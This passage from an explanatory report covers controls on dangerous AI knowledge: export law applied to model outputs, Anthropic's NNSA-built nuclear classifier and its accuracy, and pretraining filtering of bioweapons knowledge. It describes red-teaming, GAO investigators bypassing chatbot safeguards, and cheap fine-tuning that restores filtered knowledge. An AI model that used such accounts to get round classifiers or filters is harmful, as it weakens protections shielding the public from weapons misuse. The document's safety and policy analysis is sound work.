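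The Law Reform Institute, whose research the article presents, worked with an expert on the arms regulations to test models from four leading American developers. When asked straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and they kept the categories secret. The tests therefore show that the legal problem exists, but not how useful the answers would be to a foreign army.

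The rules leave it unclear who exports the information when someone in China questions an American model. The user cannot be the exporter, because the user receives the information. According to Just Security, the most defensible choice is the company that developed the model and gave the user access, at least for hosted models. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government need not show that the company intended or even knew of the export. This is the biggest difference from section 2274, which always requires proof of a state of mind. A developer with no reason to expect harm does not violate section 2274 but could still face a civil penalty under export law.

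Export law is more lenient about public information, because both sets of regulations exempt what is already published or in the public domain. But Just Security warns that many AI answers may not qualify. As in the compilation argument, a model can combine public facts into something that no source contains. The arms regulations also recognize only certain channels of publication, such as bookstores and public libraries, and answering one user does not in itself make the information public.

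The restriction also depends on the recipient. Sending information to a Canadian in Canada may need no license, while sending the same information to a South African in the United States may count as an export to South Africa. Sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal altogether. A model cannot verify a user's nationality or location, since users can misstate both. Foreign employees of an AI company raise the same issue when they use unreleased models. Lawfare describes a similar problem in safety testing, where even informal discussions with foreign nationals about how a model could help weaponize anthrax may involve controlled technical data.

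The Just Security article therefore argues that developers have no good option. They cannot classify every answer correctly in real time, and blocking every controlled subject would make the models much less useful for ordinary engineering. If they do neither, they risk penalties. The article recommends stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, and recommends that agencies consider whether foreign models already provide the same information. When it was published, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance.

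The article calls it "clear" that export controls can apply to AI outputs, and the regulations' wording supports this. Whether such controls are constitutional is less clear, because a developer could raise, on behalf of its users, the same objections that Justice Department lawyers raised in 1978 about private cryptography. For now, the government seems to find export law the more convenient tool. When the Commerce Department restricted access to two entire Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on export statutes and regulations, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

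## Anthropic's nuclear classifier and the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy has not publicly told AI developers when an answer becomes Restricted Data, but its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked on the problem with Anthropic. From 2024, the NNSA tested Anthropic's Claude models on secret government systems. It then helped the company build a classifier that detects conversations about developing nuclear weapons.

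### Testing Claude in secret

An AI company cannot easily test by itself whether its model could help someone build a nuclear bomb. Its staff can question the model, but without security clearances they may not be able to tell whether its answers are correct. Under the born secret reading of the law, a correct answer might also be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the company's computers.

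In the system card released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, Anthropic says that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and leaves them to NNSA, its formal partner since February 2024. The tests seem to have started that April. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which made the project public in November 2024, reported that NNSA had been "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet since April, which means attacking the model to find its weaknesses, in this case by trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. The pilot program ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

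The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had operated in one before. The pilot was already under way in October 2024, when President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the results. Even Anthropic receives "only high-level metrics and guidance", according to its system card. In 2024 the company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations, but it can share only what NNSA tells it.

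Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude ever gave a dangerous answer. Building a classifier suggests that NNSA or Anthropic was worried, though perhaps about future models. The arrangement also limits what Anthropic knows about its models' answers, which could help the company if the government had to prove "reason to believe" under section 2274 of the Atomic Energy Act.

### How officials can help without revealing secrets

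After about a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and the staff used it to build a classifier. Anthropic compares the classifier to an e-mail spam filter.

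This is possible because recognizing a dangerous question takes less knowledge than answering it. A museum can tell its guides to report any visitor who asks detailed questions about the alarms, without explaining how the alarms work. Similarly, a weapons expert can mark a question as worrying without revealing the answer.

The list still discloses some information, as the government's objections to the hydrogen bomb articles did, because each indicator shows the company a subject that officials consider important. NNSA could reduce this risk by using broad indicators or leaving out those that point too closely to a secret. But broad indicators will flag more students and reactor engineers, and omissions may leave gaps where the information is most sensitive. Anthropic's account does not include the list, so outsiders cannot judge how NNSA made this choice.

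NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to show NNSA its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of test prompts at more than 300.

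### What "96% accuracy" means

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it said that the program distinguished worrying from benign conversations with 96% accuracy "in preliminary testing". FedScoop and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* both repeated the figure. Anthropic's longer account has three numbers:

- The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts.
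- It flagged none of the benign ones.
- It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

These are consistent. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. If *h* is the share of harmful prompts in the test, then

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful. If the set had exactly 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and about 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

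The 96% score therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. The two separate rates are more informative but easy to confuse. Axios first reported that the classifier had mislabeled benign conversations as harmful, then corrected its story because the 5.2% were harmful conversations that the classifier had labeled benign.

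Anthropic took the absence of false alarms to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test used about 80 benign prompts, which is too few to establish this. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of raising no false alarms on 80 prompts (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45). At 95% confidence, the test rules out only false-alarm rates above about 4%.

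Even that assumes the benign prompts resembled real conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clearly benign or clearly concerning, which makes them easier to sort. It also adjusted the classifier over several rounds of feedback and does not say whether the final figures come from fresh prompts. If they don't, the classifier had an advantage it would lack with real users.

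### Why false alarms matter so much

Very few people who talk to a chatbot want to build a nuclear weapon, so even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones.

An illustration shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier detects 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These are invented numbers, not Anthropic's measurements. Among 10 million conversations, 100 are dangerous and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

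95 / (95 + 99,999) ≈ 1 / 1,050.

This classifier would label about 99% of conversations correctly, but only about 1 in 1,050 of the conversations it flagged would be dangerous. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. Catching every dangerous conversation would raise the share of flags that were correct only to about 1 in 1,000, while cutting false alarms by 99% would raise it to about 1 in 12.

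The example is probably too pessimistic about a nuclear classifier, since a request for a recipe is unlikely to set it off. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear subjects and the 1% false alarm rate applies only to those, 10 million conversations would produce about 99 false alarms, and roughly half the flags would be correct. The classifier's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how it treats ordinary conversations about nuclear subjects, which is where the published test is weakest.

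Anthropic tested the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. It soon raised false alarms when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging users who were only discussing the news. A second program, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, then reviewed flagged conversations in groups and identified these as harmless. A second check is a sensible remedy for the base-rate problem because it can remove false alarms without making the first classifier less sensitive.

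The classifier also flagged prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were running routine tests and did not know it existed. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because nobody wrote these prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts there were, and it describes them as deliberately concerning, while someone who wanted a weapon would have reason to be less obvious.

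Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic, but it gives no rates. Anthropic could estimate the false-alarm rate by reviewing a sample of flags. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed, if any.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what the company does with a flag. If a flag only leads to a second automated check, a wrongly flagged user loses some privacy. If it cuts off an answer or closes an account, a mistake would do real harm to a nuclear engineering student. Anthropic describes the experiment as monitoring.

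### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. The institute reports that she considers Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal them and the classifier is unnecessary.

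Her argument rests on the broader view that deep neural networks, the technology behind language models, cannot solve tasks outside their training data. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) took this view in *Mind the Gap*, where they also called the nuclear, chemical and biological risks of AI "hypothetical".

The history of Restricted Data gives two reasons to doubt that a model needs secrets to be dangerous. First, some sensitive information is already public, including Morland's article and Hansen's letter, and a model trained on a large part of the internet may well have learned from accounts of it. Second, the three physicists at Livermore designed a plausible bomb using only open sources. If a model could reason as well as they did, keeping secrets out of its training data would not be enough to make it safe.

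The main dispute is whether models can reason this well. Models have improved a great deal since *Mind the Gap* appeared in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes models of that year as competent at some specialized scientific and engineering skills once thought exclusive to human experts. It suggests that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a weapons program needs, and that in the worst case they could rival entire design teams within a few years. It also says that their expertise is often narrow and that they can be less reliable than human researchers. The worst case is a forecast, and no published test has shown a model designing a weapon.

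Anthropic had justified its work with NNSA by the growing capability of its models, not by any secrets Claude already held. Khlaaf gives this justification too little credit, since a safeguard against future models has to exist before those models do.

She could reply that if a model only rearranges public information, a determined user can do the same, so a classifier protects very little. This argument has some force when the user is a government with its own physicists, but less when the user is a small group without them, because a model could save that group months of reading and supply judgment it lacks.

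A classifier of this kind also sorts conversations, so it could flag someone who is trying to build a weapon even if Claude knows nothing useful, which makes "moot" too strong a word. But if the purpose is to detect such people, the classifier is a form of surveillance, and its value depends on how accurately it identifies them.

Khlaaf has a stronger case in calling the classifier theater, because neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published evidence that Claude would have helped anyone build a weapon without it. The public has to take the danger on faith, much as the National Security Agency's lawyer asked the cryptography study group to do in 1980. There are good reasons to keep the evidence secret, but Anthropic benefits from appearing responsible and should not expect everyone to be persuaded without it.

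Khlaaf and colleagues also complain that attention to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons has crowded out discussion of how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. They see the personal data in commercial models as the more urgent danger and want developers to remove it from training data. This is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't affect whether the nuclear classifier works.

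### Secrecy and material as obstacles

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 the Forum held workshops on nuclear security with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. It reported the results in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, dated January 30, 2026.

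Experts warned at the outset that progress on the subject is hard without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum therefore left out weapon design and looked at the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities. Even there, much of the information about security procedures, weak points and likely attacks is sensitive or classified. Without it, developers struggle to work out how a model could cause harm, design tests for dangerous abilities, and decide which results should worry them.

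Developers have more freedom to test their models in biology. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Amazon assessed the model for weapons risks, using automated tests and studies of how much it helped people. In one automated test, the model has to find and correct mistakes in ordinary biological laboratory protocols. Anyone can publish a test like that with its answers, whereas the answer key for a comparable test of bomb design would itself be Restricted Data.

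The Forum also concluded that the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is getting suitable nuclear material, not a lack of dangerous knowledge. It suggested that better protecting facilities and materials might be more appropriate than focusing on AI models. This conclusion suits the interests of the Forum's members, who build the models and do not run the facilities. But specialists in nuclear security took part in the workshops, and James Frank made much the same distinction between material and design when he wrote up the Livermore experiment in 1967.

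If the Forum is right, a classifier that detects weapon design content maintains the less important obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, except when a group has already stolen the material.

AI might also help someone get past the main obstacle. The workshops identified three abilities that could in theory weaken the protection of nuclear sites: piecing together public information about a facility, planning an attack, and deceiving the staff. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open about its safety and operations. That openness may have been less risky when people had to request documents and read them one by one, because a model can collect and combine them quickly. The Forum is in effect applying the compilation argument to nuclear sites rather than weapons. A classifier would need different indicators to detect this kind of request.

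The Forum lists several possible safeguards, including classifiers, tighter control of what the industry publishes, and removing certain information from models. It does not recommend one over the others, and it finds substantial uncertainty about which further measures are needed and which industry should take them. It wants future work to produce tests that do not require sensitive or classified information.

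One later proposal may show what such tests could look like. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) sets out how to measure whether a model helps people who have some technical education but no expertise in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants plan an attack that would cause at least 100 casualties. The steps in the nuclear scenario include obtaining material, transporting it and crossing a border, but not designing a bomb. Researchers can therefore run the test without weapon secrets, but the results will reveal little about the knowledge that the Atomic Energy Act protects.

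### Developments since 2025

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO reported in November 2026 that its investigators had bypassed the safeguards of four widely used chatbots, including Claude, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. Neither of GAO's two scenarios involved nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's more recent system cards vary in how prominently they cover nuclear risks. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, mentions chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones in its summary of the main risk evaluations. Anthropic had already left nuclear testing to the government, so the omission need not mean that the company has lost interest.

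An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop in 2025 that other developers could easily adopt the classifier. They would still need NNSA's cooperation to keep the indicators up to date, and both the agency and the companies take part voluntarily. In November 2024, Axios asked whether such partnerships would survive the coming change of administration. Anthropic's partnership with NNSA continued at least until the classifier was ready.

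Relations between Anthropic and the government have since worsened. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to release its technology for "any lawful use". The White House chief of staff nevertheless approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the National Security Agency, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The dispute did not concern nuclear safeguards, but disputes like it could still harm a voluntary project.

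The Energy Department, meanwhile, is bringing commercial technology closer to its secrets. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a formal push by the Trump administration for the department's national laboratories to work with frontier AI companies. It identifies opportunities for defense research but also important implications for national security, since the laboratories remain central to the American nuclear deterrent. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services, which had helped Anthropic prepare Claude for government use.

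If a laboratory trained a model on such data, Khlaaf's objection would not apply to that model, because it would have learned real secrets. The laboratory would have to guard the model's weights as it guards a classified report. A classifier that misses 5 harmful requests in 100 would be far too weak to make the model safe to offer to the public.

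## Removing biological weapons knowledge from training data

Anthropic's nuclear classifier screens conversations with Claude but does not remove knowledge from the model. Someone who gets around a classifier can still reach that knowledge, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing it from the training text.

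Most of the public research concerns biology. The Atomic Energy Act makes data on nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, but no American statute does the same for biological discoveries, so developers have to decide for themselves what is too dangerous to teach a model.

### How filtering works

A developer first has to choose what counts as dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, used WMDP-Bio, a public test with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The test comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects. It suits research because nobody has to handle real weapon secrets, but a company would have to draw a finer line. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for AI safeguards, describes two existing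 approaches: refusing broad categories of biology, or allowing more and risking misuse. A developer who filters training data has the same choice, but correcting a mistake may mean training the model again.

The next step is to screen the training documents. There are hundreds of millions of them, so the first check has to use little computing. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model compile a list of suspicious terms from the WMDP-Bio documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the full procedure, a small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it rates as dangerous. The screening took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

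The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the remaining text. For comparison, researchers also train a model on the same amount of unfiltered text, so that the filtered model does not perform worse merely because it was trained on less.

Finally, they test both models on the removed knowledge and on neighboring science. Multiple-choice tests can mislead. Random guessing on WMDP-Bio scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. They tested neighboring science with high school and college biology questions.

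### What "Deep Ignorance" found

Each model in the study had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers removed every document with enough suspicious terms, over 8% of the total, without using the classifier to check them. The "weak filter" model differed from it only in the last phase of training, which concentrates on specialized, high-quality text. In that phase, the researchers kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless, so the filter removed about 5% instead of 9%.

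O'Brien and colleagues compared these models with unfiltered ones that they had treated after training with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. They then tried to bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller body of text.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Scores at chance level in the harder version | Slightly better than filtering in the multiple-choice version |
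| After fine-tuning on weapons-related biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| After fine-tuning on unrelated text | No change | Protection quickly disappeared |
| With a passage that contains the answer | Answered well | Answered poorly |
| With fine-tuning and a passage together | Protection failed | Protection failed |

Neither method noticeably harmed unrelated abilities. Filtering withstood fine-tuning much better, probably because a filtered model never acquired the knowledge, while circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights.

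The main weakness of filtering is that models can still use the missing facts when given them in text, and many AI systems can now search the web, where they may find such text. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. Filtered models did well when they had the summary.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the same information directly, so the model might add little. This is a good argument when the answer is in one paper, but it is weaker when the model helps by finding many papers and working out how they fit together, which is the compilation problem again. The test did not measure that kind of help because it supplied one short passage at a time.

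The study has other limits. The models were small and deliberately not very capable. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions rather than practical tasks, and they acknowledge that other attacks might have worked better than theirs. They also tried training models on deliberately false biology, which gave no clear benefit over filtering alone.

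O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is also not much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. They did not release the documents their filter removed. The Department of Energy withheld the Livermore physicists' reading list, probably for a similar reason.

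Filtering may also work against only some dangers. When other researchers removed rude and hateful text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge. If they are right, filtering suits weapons knowledge better than it suits most other dangers.

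### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic published its own results the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. On multiple-choice questions about such weapons, where guessing scores 25%, filtering reduced a medium-sized model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

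(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The calculation is correct, but it makes a small effect sound large. The unfiltered model scored less than nine percentage points above guessing. The filtered model gave about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions, so it kept two thirds of that advantage.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology at the filter setting they chose. When they filtered more aggressively, performance on chemistry and biology fell most.

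To build the filter, they compared six ways of detecting dangerous text, using artificial documents because they had no labeled real ones. Giving a large model written instructions about what to flag was the most accurate, but it was too expensive for the whole training set. They therefore used a smaller classifier, with the large model as a second check in one version. That version slightly increased the trained model's weapons knowledge, which they suspect happened because the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. The main test of Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a similar weakness.

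In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford University) and Radford (independent) tried removing individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and checked whether the models still learned biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The filtering slightly reduced performance on biology.

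Rathi and Radford also addressed the common worry that a model with little knowledge of a subject could not recognize questions it should refuse. After some training in refusal, the models whose training data had words and phrases removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many questions on other subjects. But filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily permit one branch and forbid another.

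Filtering training data to keep dangerous knowledge from the public also withholds it from trusted customers who may need it, such as vaccine laboratories, and training a second, unfiltered model for them is very expensive. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents a possible solution, developed with the company AE Studio. The method adds a removable compartment to the model for each sensitive subject. During training, only the virology compartment learns from text about virology, and the developer can later delete that compartment or leave it in place.

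The researchers used four compartments, including one for nuclear physics, so a single training run could produce 16 versions of the model. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering the training data. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the technical paper on the method, explains that labels on the training data determine which compartment learns from each text, so a developer still has to decide what is dangerous and find it in the data.

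*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes labeling hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, because removal can also damage the model's knowledge of neighboring science. A special marker is placed before hazardous sentences during training, so the model learns both the content and that it is sensitive. Chen and colleagues had earlier objected to marking in general because the model still acquires the knowledge, and a user might extract it. This objection is especially serious for open-weight models.

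It is hard to establish how much companies filter training data in practice. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the training data of its open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for "Deep Ignorance", told the magazine that companies could certainly do such work but "are incredibly secretive" about it. Anthropic mentions filtering and classification in general terms in its account of how it trained its September 2026 models, but does not say whether these steps removed weapons knowledge.

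### Whether a model can work out what it never read

A filtered model that gives a dangerous answer may have learned it from text the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in them. Re-derivation instead means working out the missing information from permitted knowledge, as the Livermore physicists did with a bomb design.

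Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a model can re-derive information filtered from its training data. Such a test would need experts to judge the answers of a highly capable model trained without the information and cut off from the web. If the model succeeded, the test would produce the information the filter was meant to withhold.

The closest evidence comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of these sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of some models.

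The filtered models were worse at predictions about viral proteins but performed almost the same on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Removing only some families of viruses from the training data worsened predictions mainly for those families, so knowledge of one family did not readily make up for missing data on another.

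But the filtered models did fill in some of the missing knowledge. On a test of predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, they improved with size about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on data about non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind.

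These results are mildly encouraging for filtering, but unlike frontier language models, the models in the study could not reason through a problem in steps. The study also tested only one type of model, trained each version once, and measured skill at prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues also found that anyone with the removed data could undo the filtering cheaply, restoring the largest protein model's performance for less than $80 in computing. They estimated that reversing the protection in "Deep Ignorance" would cost less than $100 if suitable text were available. The cost rose with the size of the protein models, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones, but this is an extrapolation.

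The rest of the debate is conjecture. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, who led "Deep Ignorance", worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to hold as models improve. Anthropic raises the possibility that some dangerous abilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Rathi and Radford note that some text may improve a forbidden ability without containing any forbidden knowledge, so a classifier that looks for the knowledge will miss it.

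Re-deriving withheld knowledge may be harder in biology than in bomb design. The Livermore physicists could get a long way from general laws and calculation, whereas many biological facts come from experiments and are hard to predict. A model that never read the result of an experiment may be unable to deduce it. Filtering is therefore more likely to keep particular experimental results from a model than general methods or problem-solving skill. This too is an inference, and a model that could run experiments or use specialized software might still obtain the missing results.

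### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's system card of September 1, 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

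Outsiders have examined the second part of that judgment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out how heavily that part depends on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test the reviewers found for the CB-2 threshold was one that Anthropic introduced in May 2026.

A list of forbidden subjects suits the CB-1 danger (known weapons) much better than the CB-2 one (new weapons), because a filter can only look for weapons that documents already describe. The developer could instead remove the general skills needed to invent a new weapon, but researchers use many of the same skills to develop vaccines and drugs. Filtering out known weapons might still hinder an inventor, since new designs usually build on old ones, but nobody has measured by how much.

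The born secret rule handles new discoveries better than a training data filter does, at least on paper, because it covers them without anyone adding them to a list. A filter can also cover a whole subject, but it removes only text that exists when the developer trains the model, so it has no effect on what the model, or someone using it, discovers later.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so both have the same knowledge of biology. They differ in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and other fields, while vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards.

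### Whether information is what novices lack

Filtering protects people only if would-be attackers lack information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

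Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

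The models helped in smaller ways. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

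This is weak evidence that language models are harmless. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish the central tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also used mid-2025 models, mainly those available before GPT-5, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The results therefore do not contradict Anthropic's judgment that its September 2026 model has reached CB-1.

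The trial suggests that novices lack more than information. Both groups could read the scientific literature online, yet over 90% of each failed to complete the central tasks. Both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to do things that are hard to explain in writing. The Livermore experiment could not test this kind of tacit knowledge. But the cell-growing task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and far more people completed it without a teacher than the researchers had expected.

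Bad information was also an obstacle. In a DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. A more accurate model might have helped more, which is a reason to filter training data before models improve.

The trial did not compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so it cannot show how much filtering would have reduced the help. It also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The paper names two funders, one of which is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

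### Biology and bomb design compared

Biology, like encryption and unlike bomb design, has many civilian users, including hospitals, drug companies and universities. A filter that removes too much could make a model worse for many honest users. Experiments so far have found little damage to models' performance in neighboring sciences, but they measured it mainly with exam questions and text prediction, not with the work of practicing virologists.

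The case for controlling information is stronger in biology than in the nuclear field because material obstacles are weaker. The Frontier Model Forum says biosecurity benefits less from physical barriers and mature security arrangements than nuclear security does. Biology has no single scarce material like plutonium to guard, so the need for knowledge and skill is a larger share of what hinders an attacker.

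Prior publication further weakens that case. Unlike the government's weapon designers, biologists have published their findings in open journals for generations. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the data relevant to protein models is already in the public domain. Filtering this literature out of training data doesn't stop people from reading it, so at best it denies them a model that can quickly explain the material and answer repeated questions.

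Unpublished data are easier to protect. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data that models need for dangerous tasks, and their finding that models depended on data from each virus family gives this idea some support. Access controls would resemble Restricted Data more closely than a training filter does, because they would apply to people as well as models. They could also be much narrower than the Atomic Energy Act if they covered particular collections of data instead of everything on a subject.

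## Restricting whole AI models and AI research

A classifier or a training filter withholds one subject and leaves the rest of an AI model usable. In June 2026 the US government restricted two whole models because it doubted that Anthropic's safeguards would hold. Some researchers want to go further and restrict research on how to build more capable models, citing the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

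### The order of June 12

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company reported that the model had found weaknesses in every operating system and browser (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, many of which ran important infrastructure.

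On June 9 the company released a successor in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to trusted partners. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with classifiers that blocked risky cybersecurity tasks, and anyone could use it.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required the company to apply for a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The order therefore covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

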